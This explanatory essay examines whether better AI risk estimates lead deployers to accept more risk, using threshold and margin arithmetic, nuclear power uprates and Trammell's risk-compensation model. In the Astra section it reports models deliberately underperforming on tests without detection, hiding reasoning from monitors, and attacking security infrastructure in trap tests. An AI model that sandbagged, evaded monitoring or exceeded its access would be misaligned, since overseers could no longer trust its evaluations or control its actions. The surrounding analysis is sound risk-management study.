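# Do better AI risk estimates lead deployers to accept more risk?

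## What a deployer decides and what a risk estimate tells it

An AI company that has finished a new model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. A bank or hospital that wants to use the model makes a similar decision later. Anyone who makes such a decision is a *deployer*, whether they built the system or adopted it (an adopting organisation is also called an operator). Deployers base the decision partly on a *risk estimate*, which gives the probability and severity of harm from the system and how uncertain those figures are.

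Estimates of AI risk are still poor, and researchers are trying to improve them. A *better estimate* is closer to the true risk or less uncertain, and it may be higher or lower than the estimate it replaces. Better estimates could reduce harm, but they might not if deployers respond by releasing more systems or accepting more harm from each. People have long worried about a similar effect with safety equipment. If drivers in safer cars drive faster, they lose some of the safety benefit.

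### How OpenAI came to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the steps of a release decision. OpenAI sets its limits in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous abilities and what the company must do when a model reaches them. The top level for cyberattacks is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

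On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra may have achieved a perfect score only because the answers were in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a test against a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra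 had reached the Critical level.

Before announcing this conclusion on 1 September, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. On tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps by giving models very hard tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the work. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Under OpenAI's procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such evidence, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

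Astra came out on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra had more control than Sol over what its written reasoning revealed. It also reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

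Neither September announcement gives a probability that Astra will contribute to a severe attack. OpenAI made a qualitative judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

### Limits, margins and exposure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual process, in which an organisation estimates the risk and compares it with a limit it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safety measures and estimates again. The limit is a *risk threshold*, the highest likelihood and severity of harm at which a deployer will still go ahead. Older industries more often put a number on this limit. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

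Astra's Critical level is a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt without a stated probability of harm. If Astra crosses it, OpenAI learns what the model can do. The threshold does not account for how many criminals could access that ability, how many of them would want to, or how quickly defenders repair their systems, all of which also affect the risk.

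Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. But they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are "highly unreliable". They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. Better estimates could therefore change which kind of threshold a company uses to decide on a release, as well as the risk figure it compares with the threshold.

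Since any estimate may be wrong, a careful deployer leaves room for error. Suppose its threshold for some harm is 1 in 10,000 a year, but it thinks its estimates could be ten times too low. It then releases only systems with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year or less. The gap between the estimated risk and the threshold is the *margin*.

Total harm also depends on *exposure*, the amount of risky activity that takes place, such as miles driven, loans made or systems deployed. If a company halves the chance of harm per conversation but the number of conversations triples, expected harm rises by 50%.

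*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds to what rival systems already cause, and is unrelated to the margin. If attackers can get the same exploits from a competitor's model, releasing a second model adds less risk than it would if it were the only one. A deployer that reasons this way can find a release acceptable even when the absolute risk is high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows this reasoning if the company explains it and if, where it plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust approve.

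### Where the estimates come from

Most of the published evidence comes from capability tests like those on Astra. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, since it does not measure harm or its likelihood. The tests also get harder to interpret as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

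Expert judgement fills some of the gap. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives such a judgement as a number, but that number concerns AI as a whole, so nobody could use it to decide whether to release one model. Expert judgement is more useful inside a *risk model*, which sets out a chain of events from a hazard to a harm and attaches a likelihood and a severity to it. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal might get access to the AI model, get round its safeguards, obtain a working exploit, and use it on a hospital whose computers have the flaw it targets. The modeller estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these estimates to get the likelihood of the whole chain.

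The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" can change an estimate tenfold. Suppose two steps each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, both happen 1% of the time. If any gang skilled enough for one nearly always manages the other, both happen close to 10% of the time. Touzet and colleagues find that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies, and that published scenarios usually do not cover the whole path from hazard to harm.

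Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which combine tests, safeguards and argument into an overall verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives probabilities mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". It lists some limitations, including that models might hide their abilities better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

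Outside reviewers have not always agreed with the verdicts. Anthropic's February report put the catastrophic risk from automated research at "very low". The evaluation group METR replied, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support this. METR was criticizing the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

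The uncertainty has deeper causes. Touzet and colleagues note that AI has little historical record from which to estimate probabilities, and that developers have no blueprint to reason from because they fit models to data instead of designing them part by part. Behaviour in a laboratory is also a weak guide to behaviour elsewhere. The result is *ambiguity*, or uncertainty about the probability itself. A casino faces risk without ambiguity because it knows the exact odds at its roulette table, whereas a company that asks how likely its model is to help cause a disaster does not know the odds.

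### Protection and information

Making a system safer is different from learning how safe it is, but the two are easy to confuse because the same team often does both in the same week. Training Astra to refuse more requests for attack code is protection, because fewer attackers get help whether or not anybody measures the difference. Running ExploitBench provided information. The test didn't change how dangerous Astra was, and the result could affect harm only through what OpenAI did next. Monitoring does both, because it can stop a harmful action and also shows the company how often such actions occur.

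A better risk estimate does not by itself make anyone safer. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had found that filters against help with biological weapons were missing from contractors' exchanges with its models for eleven months. Anthropic revised its February risk assessment for the worse. The new assessment was more accurate, but revising it did not reduce the risk the way switching on the filters does.

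Published risk ratings often mix the two kinds of change. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The models had also become more capable since February. Readers can't tell from the two labels alone how much the danger had grown and how much Anthropic had learned about existing danger.

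Protection also differs from information in that it lowers the risk when it works, whereas information can raise or lower the estimate. A deployer who reasons consistently cannot expect information to lower its estimate on average. Suppose the current estimate is 2%, and a planned test has a 75% chance of moving it to 1% and a 25% chance of moving it to 5%. The average of the possible results is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, the same as the current estimate. If the average were lower, the deployer should already have lowered its estimate before running the test.

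Better risk estimates tend to reduce a deployer's uncertainty. A deployer that kept a wide safety margin only because it distrusted its estimates may now feel it has room to take more risk, as a driver with better brakes might. This is the most likely way that better information could have the same effect on a deployer as a safety measure.

### From safer cars to better forecasts

*Risk compensation* is riskier behaviour in response to greater safety. Imagine brakes that would cut a driver's chance of a crash by 20% if nothing else changed. If the driver speeds up and the chance falls by only 5%, the driver has offset three quarters of the gain. A driver who speeds up even more could offset the whole gain, or become more likely to crash than before. *Risk homeostasis* is the stronger claim that people return to a fixed target level of risk, so they always offset the whole gain.

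The argument that runs from drivers to AI deployers has four premises:

1. People given more protection take more risk.
2. A better estimate works on them as protection does.
3. Organisations that rely on risk models behave the same way.
4. AI deployers are such organisations.

So better AI risk estimates lead to more accepted harm.

Even if all four premises hold, whether actual harm increases depends on how much of the safety gain deployers offset by accepting more risk. A driver who offsets three quarters of the gain from new brakes is in one sense taking more risk than before, but is still less likely to crash. Harm would increase only if deployers offset more than 100% of the gain from better estimates, which would be a stronger response than this driver's.

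The claim about protected people would be in doubt if comparable groups with and without a safety device behaved alike, or if the change in behaviour offset only a trivial part of the device's benefit. The groups must be comparable because cautious drivers may buy safer cars, and so may reckless drivers who expect to need them. The accident record of a car's owners is therefore not enough to test the claim.

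If people simply take more care when they learn that a risk is higher than they thought, and less when they learn that it is lower, that would be evidence against treating an estimate as a form of protection. Information would then make some people bolder and others more careful, whereas a seat belt is supposed to make people bolder. The sharpest test keeps the best guess the same and reduces only the uncertainty around it. If people then take no more risk, the idea that an estimate acts as protection fails in the form that matters most for deployers with wide safety margins.

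Committees, regulators and lawyers may keep an organisation's behaviour steady where an individual's would drift. If firms kept the same exposure and margins after adopting better risk models, that would count against the third premise. A firm that expanded after adopting a model is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because it may have adopted the model to expand, or expanded because borrowing was cheap.

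The premise fails if AI deployers do not rely on risk estimates in the relevant sense. In the Astra announcements, the limit was a capability threshold and the verdict on safeguards was given in words rather than numbers, so it is unclear what a more accurate probability of harm would have changed. The premise would also be weaker if deployers regularly held systems back when estimates rose but did not release more when estimates fell or became more certain. One case of restraint does not show this pattern. Anthropic reported a higher risk in August and had no plan to release its stronger internal model, as Axios noted, but that does not establish that the estimate caused the restraint.

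## Three ways of accepting more risk: more deployments, thinner margins, higher thresholds

A deployer whose risk estimates have improved can accept more harm in three ways. It can deploy more systems, or use them more widely, while holding each to the same threshold and margin. It can keep the threshold and leave a thinner margin below it. Or it can raise the threshold.

One inequality covers all three ways. A deployer goes ahead if r + m ≤ T, where r is the system's estimated risk, m is the margin the deployer requires and T is the threshold. A better estimate changes r and may lead the deployer to shrink m, but T changes only if someone decides to change it. Only a deployer that raises T will accept a risk it would previously have refused even if it had known the risk exactly.

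Expected harm is the sum of the true risks of all the systems in use. It can rise in any of the three ways, so a rise does not show that anyone has become more tolerant of harm.

### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose that deploying a system brings a benefit B, and that an incident would cause a loss L in the same units. If the probability of an incident is p, deploying is worth B − pL on average, while holding back is worth nothing. Deploying is therefore better when pL is less than B, or

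p < B / L.

For a system that brings in $3 million and could cause a $100 million incident, the threshold is 3%.

Weather forecasters use this rule in reverse. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* considers someone who can pay C to avoid a loss L. Not paying costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the loss, so the person should pay when p is above C / L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. For an AI deployer, the precaution is to withhold the system, and C is the benefit forgone.

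The threshold, B / L, does not depend on how accurate the risk estimate is, so better estimates alone give a deployer no reason to raise it. A deployer does have a reason to raise it if the system becomes more valuable, or if an incident would do less damage, for example because hospitals keep better backups.

A company may raise its risk threshold as its estimates improve without becoming more tolerant of harm. For example, a company that could tolerate a 5% risk may have written 3% into its policy because it distrusted its own figures. If it later changes the policy to 5%, it has only removed a hidden safety margin. Outsiders can distinguish this from a higher tolerance for harm only if the company publishes the margin and the threshold separately.

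Conversely, a limit can permit more harm without any change in its wording. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI organisations now assess marginal risk, using different baselines, including human performance. Suppose a company's policy lets it add one percentage point to the risk that rival systems already cause. If the rivals' risk is 2%, the total may reach 3%. If the rivals' risk grows to 5%, the same policy allows a total of 6%.

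The formula is also a simplification because, as Richardson points out, it assumes that people can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their average expense in the long run. A deployer that one incident would ruin should set its threshold below B / L, because it may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

### One hundred systems

Imagine 100 systems ready for release. Fifty have a 1% chance of causing an incident and fifty have a 9% chance. A deployer that cannot tell them apart has to treat each as a 5% risk, so it releases all of them or none. With perfect estimates, it could choose which ones to release.

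| Threshold | What the deployer knows | Systems deployed | Expected incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | Only the average risk | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | Each system's risk | 50 | 0.5 |
| 6% | Only the average risk | 100 | 5 |
| 6% | Each system's risk | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Each system's risk | 100 | 5 |

A deployer with a 3% threshold releases nothing until perfect estimates reveal that half of its systems are safe enough, so its expected incidents rise from 0 to 0.5. With a 6% threshold, it would have released everything, and the same estimates cut expected incidents from 5 to 0.5 by revealing that half are too dangerous. Whether better estimates raise or lower harm therefore depends on what the deployer would have done without them.

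The effect changes sign where the threshold crosses the average risk, which is 5% here. Risk estimates also help the deployer most at that point, since Richardson shows that forecasts are most useful when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the event's average frequency. A deployer with a threshold below 1% or above 9% gains nothing from perfect estimates, because it would treat all 100 systems the same way with or without them.

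A real company can be in both positions at once. OpenAI could open Astra's restricted cyber abilities to more users after a reassuring estimate. If the estimate were alarming, it could withdraw the parts of the model already in public use or add safeguards to them.

In the last row of the table, a deployer with perfect estimates raises its threshold from 3% to 10%. It then releases all 100 systems, and expected incidents rise from 0.5 to 5. If the deployer had started with no way to tell the systems apart, and had improved its estimates and raised its threshold in the same year, expected incidents would have risen from 0 to 5. If the estimates came first, they account for 0.5 of the increase and the higher threshold for 4.5. If the threshold came first, it accounts for all 5, because a deployer that accepts 10% would release every system even if it knew only their average risk. Nobody can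 tell from the release count alone which change mattered. That requires a record of both what the deployer believed and what it chose, which experimenters can collect more easily than outsiders watching a company.

### Thinner margins

Suppose a deployer requires the upper 95% bound on a system's risk to stay under 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, this bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the central estimate. Reducing the standard error from 2 percentage points to 0.5 shrinks this margin from 3.3 points to 0.8, which raises the highest acceptable central estimate from 1.7% to 4.2%.

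The threshold is 5% in both cases. But if 100 systems all had the highest estimate allowed, and the estimates were right on average, the deployer would expect 1.7 incidents in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

A more precise estimate can also stop a release. A system with a central estimate of 1.5% and a standard error of 2 points passes. If a more precise test then estimates the risk at 4.6% with a standard error of 0.5 points, the upper bound is 5.4% and the system fails.

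A deployer can thin its margin only if it has one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building documented arguments that a system is safe enough, describes an organisation that accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. Elsewhere the guide recommends confidence bounds, but this example compares only the two numbers. If the standard error of the score were 0.05, the upper confidence bound would be 0.26 and the system would fail.

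The rule p < B / L has no margin in it either. A deployer that cares only about average results would treat a system that is equally likely to be a 1% risk or a 9% risk as a 5% risk. It would need a margin only if it suspected that its estimates tended to be too low. Other deployers may keep a margin because they dislike ambiguity, or because they would rather hold back a safe system than release a dangerous one. Thinning a margin is dangerous because the errors may be larger than the deployer believes.

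### Nuclear plants that measured better and ran harder

US nuclear plants have made this trade openly for a quarter of a century, calling it "measurement uncertainty recapture". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant owners to calculate what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant. From 1974, owners using the standard method had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, because their instruments might read low.

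Owners calculate a reactor's power from a heat balance, which depends heavily on the flow of water into the steam system. The usual instrument infers this flow from the pressure drop across a narrow section of pipe. In the 1990s manufacturers offered ultrasonic meters, some of which time sound pulses through the water, and promised smaller errors. Owners asked to use the reduction in error to raise power. In September 1999 the NRC let Comanche Peak Unit 2 in Texas raise its power by 1%, and in 2000 it changed the rule for all plants.

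The NRC (2007) gives the arithmetic in a notice to plant owners. If an owner shows that its power measurement is uncertain by only 0.5%, it no longer needs the other 1.5 points of the 2% margin and can apply to raise the licensed power to 101.5% of the old limit. Adding 0.5% for error gives 102%, the level that the accident analysis already covered.

In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000) explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that the 2% was there solely to cover errors in measuring power. This was partly an inference, because the 1974 rule referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests there were others, and the NRC found no record of why anyone had picked 2%. The NRC also relied on larger reserves elsewhere in the analysis. Experiments suggested that the standard method overpredicted the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel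 by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, whereas an extra 1% of power would raise it by about 15 degrees.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, argued that better meters made plants safer because a plant would be less likely to exceed the power level in its analysis. The Commission did not accept this argument for plants that used the new rule to raise their power. It said that higher power could reduce the overall margin of safety, "albeit probably only slightly", but still let plants raise their power, saying that a small, controlled reduction could be acceptable.

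Many owners took up the offer. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026) counts 73 such increases, typically of 1% to 2% each. Together they add about 1,150 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of one large reactor. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists ten more, eight of them due in 2027.

One of the new meters, Crossflow, was less accurate than its makers believed. In March 2000 the NRC accepted that it could measure flow to within 0.5% with 95% confidence. But according to *CROSSFLOW* (Lyon, 2006), a draft evaluation by an NRC engineer, all four reactors at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois ran above their licensed power for years, by between 1.07% and 2.62%. The overpower came to light in August 2003, four years after Braidwood started using the meter. Swirling water in the pipes upset the meter at some plants and noise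 contaminated its signal at others, so the laboratory calibration did not hold.

Byron and Braidwood had used Crossflow to correct their older instruments without raising their licensed limits, so they still had the full 2% margin. At one Byron reactor, the error exceeded that margin. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska got permission to raise its limit in January 2004. According to the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, its owner had not yet used the new limit when it asked in May to return to the old one, after Westinghouse warned that the meter might be inaccurate. The NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow in 2007. It judged the safety significance low because the other reserves in the accident analyses were large enough to absorb the error.

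A deployer that thins its margin relies on its standard error, which is itself an estimate. In the earlier calculation, a deployer that believes its standard error is 0.5 points will release a system with a central estimate of 4.2%. If the true standard error is 2 points, the upper bound is 7.5%, well over the limit. The nuclear regulator could check a meter against physical measurements and had a reserve of hundreds of degrees. AI deployers have much less to check their estimates against, and nobody has measured a comparable reserve for them.

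### Why the estimates of chosen systems err low

A deployer that releases the systems with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick those whose risk it has underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this happens even when the estimates are right on average. Their paper is about choosing the option with the highest estimated value, but choosing the lowest estimated risk works the same way. If three options are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one unit, the best-looking option will appear, on average, 0.85 units better than it is.

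The effect fades as the errors get smaller relative to the real differences between the options, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that it fades more slowly than the original paper reported. If the true values lie one typical error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 of a typical error, not 0.22 as first reported. If they lie two typical errors apart, the shortfall is 0.21 of a typical error. Halving the error moves a deployer from the first case to the second. Since the typical error is then also half as large, the shortfall drops by about four fifths.

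In the example of the 100 systems, suppose the deployer has a 3% threshold and a test that misreads three systems in ten, reporting a 1% risk as 9% or a 9% risk as 1%. The deployer releases the 50 systems that test at 1%, but only 35 of them are 1% risks and the other 15 are 9% risks. It expects 0.5 incidents when it should expect 1.7. The average true risk of the released systems is 3.4%, so the deployer is unknowingly exceeding its own threshold. The estimates still average the correct 5% over all 100 systems, because the underestimates among the released systems cancel out the overestimates among those held back.

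If the test misclassifies only one system in ten, expected incidents fall to 0.9. At one in fifty, they fall to 0.58. The deployer keeps the same threshold and releases 50 systems each time, so here greater accuracy reduces harm without changing the number of deployments.

A deployer can also correct for the problem by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar systems, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to online product experiments. In the simplest version, the weight on the estimate is the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the error. Suppose true risks average 5% with a standard deviation of 4 points. An estimate of 1% with a standard error of 4 points then gets half the weight and becomes 3%. With a standard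 error of 1 point, it becomes about 1.2%.

Mudd and colleagues tested a more flexible version on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Its average error was about a fifth smaller than that of the uncorrected estimates. The method works well if the deployer knows roughly how true risks are distributed, but that is hard to learn from AI's short record.

Competition adds another round of selection. In an auction for drilling rights, the bidder who most overestimates the oil tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 lease sale in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also reports that in experimental auctions, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. Similarly, when several AI companies have comparable models, the one with the lowest risk estimate is likely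 to release first. Even if each company's estimates were right on average, the first release would tend to come from a company that had underestimated the danger.

### Is more deployment simply the benefit of knowing more?

One may object that the first way of accepting more risk, more deployments, is not a problem. With a 3% threshold, better estimates lead the deployer to release 50 systems that it would always have been willing to release had it known how safe they were. If each brings in $3 million and an incident costs $100 million, the 50 systems yield $150 million in benefits and $50 million in expected losses, where before they yielded nothing. On this view, the extra 0.5 expected incidents don't count against better estimates, because the deployments were worth the risk.

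The objection is sound if the deployer bears the losses itself. The deployer could have ignored the new estimates and kept holding everything back, so it cannot expect to be worse off for having them. Richardson's user of weather forecasts is in this position because they pay for both the precautions and the storm damage.

The losses from an AI deployment often fall on people other than the deployer. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, much of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. If they get none of the benefit, better estimates have raised their expected number of incidents from zero to 0.5, at an expected cost of $50 million. The deployer could compensate them in full and still be $100 million ahead, so the objection holds if the law makes the deployer pay. The objection is weaker where the harm is death, or a disaster too large for any company to cover.

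Shifting losses onto others also raises the deployer's preferred threshold. If the deployer bears only half of each $100 million loss, its threshold is 3 / 50, or 6%, while a threshold based on everyone's losses would still be 3%. In the original example, better estimates then help outsiders, because without them a deployer with a 6% threshold would have released all 100 systems.

But suppose the safer 50 systems carry a 5% risk instead of 1%. The average risk is now 7%, so without better estimates the deployer releases nothing. With perfect estimates it releases the 50 safer systems and expects 2.5 incidents. The benefits are $150 million and the expected losses are $250 million. The deployer pays half the losses and comes out $25 million ahead, while everyone else loses $125 million. Better estimates leave people worse off overall, even though the estimates are correct and no threshold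 has changed, because the deployer releases systems whose risk is below its own 6% threshold but above the 3% threshold that would be best for everyone together.

When the NRC invited comments on its change to the 2% margin, four utilities, the Nuclear Energy Institute and a company that made the meters responded, all in favour. Nobody whose only stake was living near a reactor commented, so the regulator had to weigh the risk to residents against the value of the extra power. A regulator that held AI deployers to the 3% threshold would have blocked all 100 systems in the second example but still allowed the fifty 1% systems in the first.

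## Models in which more safety or better knowledge leads to more harm

In the examples so far, a deployer could only release a system or hold it back. An AI company also chooses how capable a system to build and how widely to offer it. Because of these choices, safer technology can leave everyone in more danger, even if the company understands the risk perfectly. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), shows how, using a model of a single AI lab.

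### A lab that chooses how far to go

In Trammell's model, a deployed system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. People outside the lab have already done some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The probability of survival is

e^(−C/S).

Survival is certain if C is zero. It falls as C rises, and it falls more slowly if S is large.

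A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and survival is worth C + k. The term k is the value of life without the system, so it is positive if the lab prefers no AI to a catastrophe. Trammell measures C in units of the lab's own utility, so one more unit of C is whatever increase in capability or deployment makes the lab one unit better off.

The lab maximises its expected utility, e^(−C/S) × (C + k). A small increase in C raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where these rates are equal, which gives

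C = S − k.

If S is below k, the lab deploys nothing.

Suppose k is 1. When S is 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 0.61. When S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the probability drops to 0.47. If the lab had stayed at C = 1, the extra safety work would have raised the probability of survival to 0.78, so its response offsets almost 180% of the gain. The lab's expected utility still rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so it isn't making a mistake. It accepts a greater chance of catastrophe in return for a better result if things go well.

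The outcome depends on k. If k is 0, the lab always sets C equal to S, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work people do. Risk homeostasis predicts the same complete offset, although this lab has no target level of risk. If k is negative, so the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises survival.

### Why the lab turns safety into capability

Trammell explains the result by comparing the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots get cheaper and the shopper regards the two as substitutes, they buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Safety work similarly reduces how much survival the lab must give up for more capability. If S doubles, the lab can double C without lowering its chance of survival. A lab with a positive k treats capability and survival partly as substitutes, so it responds by increasing capability so much that its chance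 of survival falls.

This can continue only while the lab benefits from more capability. Trammell therefore also considers a lab that cannot benefit from raising C beyond some limit. The table shows what happens if k is 1 and the limit is 3.

| Safety work (S) | Best C, no limit | Survival | Best C, limit of 3 | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
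| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

With the limit, survival falls as S rises to 4, then recovers because the lab can no longer use the extra safety.

Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. Airlines didn't offset these gains by flying recklessly, because that would have saved passengers little more than a few minutes and a little money on each ticket. The example switches measures halfway, from the total number of crashes to the chance of a crash on each flight.

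Trammell uses heroin as an example of an activity far below its limit. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol because, he argues, its danger puts people off. If it became exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects that more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a thought experiment, and he notes that the law and social disapproval also discourage heroin use, though both do so largely because the drug is so dangerous.

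The weakest part of the model is the formula for survival, which Trammell chose for simplicity, since nobody knows which formula comes closest for AI. He writes that his results also hold if survival is S/(C + S). With that formula, however, once S exceeds k, a lab always gains from raising C, so it raises C to whatever limit there is. If k is 1 and the limit is 3, survival drops from 1 to 0.25 when S passes 1, but then rises from 0.40 to 0.57 as S increases from 2 to 4. With another formula he mentions, 1 − C²/S, the same increase in S lowers survival only from 0.85 to 0.81.

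Trammell takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. He thinks people usually offset only some of a safety gain, partly because they take time to respond and are safer in the meantime.

### When the lab learns that it was wrong

The lab in the basic model knows S exactly. Trammell also considers labs that misjudge S, but he does not work out what happens when they learn its true value. The calculation below is not his, but it applies his original formula to that case, with k = 1 and no limit on C.

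Suppose the true S is 4. A pessimistic lab that thinks S is 2 chooses C = 1, and its chance of survival is 0.78. If a better estimate corrects its error, the lab moves to C = 3 and its chance of survival falls to 0.47. An optimistic lab that thinks S is 8 chooses C = 7, and its chance of survival is 0.17. The same correction moves this lab down to C = 3 and raises its chance of survival to 0.47.

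The correction makes both labs better off by their own standards, raising expected utility to 1.89 from 1.56 for the pessimist and 1.39 for the optimist. But if a lab is equally likely to be the pessimist or the optimist, its average chance of survival falls slightly, from 0.48 to 0.47.

A better estimate can also remove uncertainty without correcting an error. Suppose a lab that maximises expected utility knows only that S is equally likely to be 2 or 8. It chooses a C of about 4.4, and its average chance of survival is 0.34. If it learns the true S first, it chooses C = 1 or C = 7, and its average chance of survival is 0.51. Information makes this lab safer because it would otherwise gamble on S being 8.

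A cautious lab might instead plan for an S of 2 until it knows more. It chooses C = 1, which gives an average survival of 0.74. Once it learns the true S, it behaves like the other lab, and its average survival falls to 0.51. The same information therefore makes the other lab safer but the cautious lab more dangerous, because only the cautious lab had a safety margin to give up.

Trammell suggests evaluations as a possible alternative to safety work. If decision-makers think a system is safer than it is, evaluations can show them the danger. He adds that this "might backfire to some extent too", though for different reasons. His argument fits the optimistic lab. A pessimistic lab would respond to an accurate evaluation by raising C, much as he fears labs will respond to safety work.

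### Are labs holding back?

One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that the model described AI labs, because it requires them to be holding back a great deal for safety, and the commenter did not think they were. A lab already going at full speed cannot speed up in response to safety work, so the work makes it safer.

Trammell agreed that labs were not showing much restraint in 2024, but he expected this to change once they could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. OpenAI has since shown some restraint by delaying Astra and restricting its cyber abilities. It is not known how much more OpenAI would release if its estimate of the risk fell.

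The commenter also argued that if labs start to hold back, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to press ahead, and that work giving labs a shared picture of the risk would restrain it. The commenter thought that evaluations and much technical safety research already do this. Trammell replied that if so, the worry about risk compensation is a reason to make sure safety research keeps doing it.

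The optimistic and pessimistic labs show why a shared understanding could help. Suppose both deploy, either could independently cause a catastrophe, and neither gains nor loses from the other's success. The chance that both avoid catastrophe rises from 0.14 to 0.22 when they learn the true S, because the optimist's drop from C = 7 to C = 3 reduces the risk more than the pessimist's rise from C = 1 to C = 3 increases it.

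This works only if both labs believe the new estimate. If the pessimist accepts the good news while the optimist dismisses the bad, the chance falls to 0.08. Labs have a motive to be selective in this way, because accepting bad news would mean giving up something they want.

### Safer technology in a race

Real labs care whether their rivals succeed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that safety work can also lead to more harm between rivals. In their model, two states race to deploy a military technology. Each gains knowledge over time, partly by luck, and can deploy now or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but also a higher chance of causing a disaster that harms both states.

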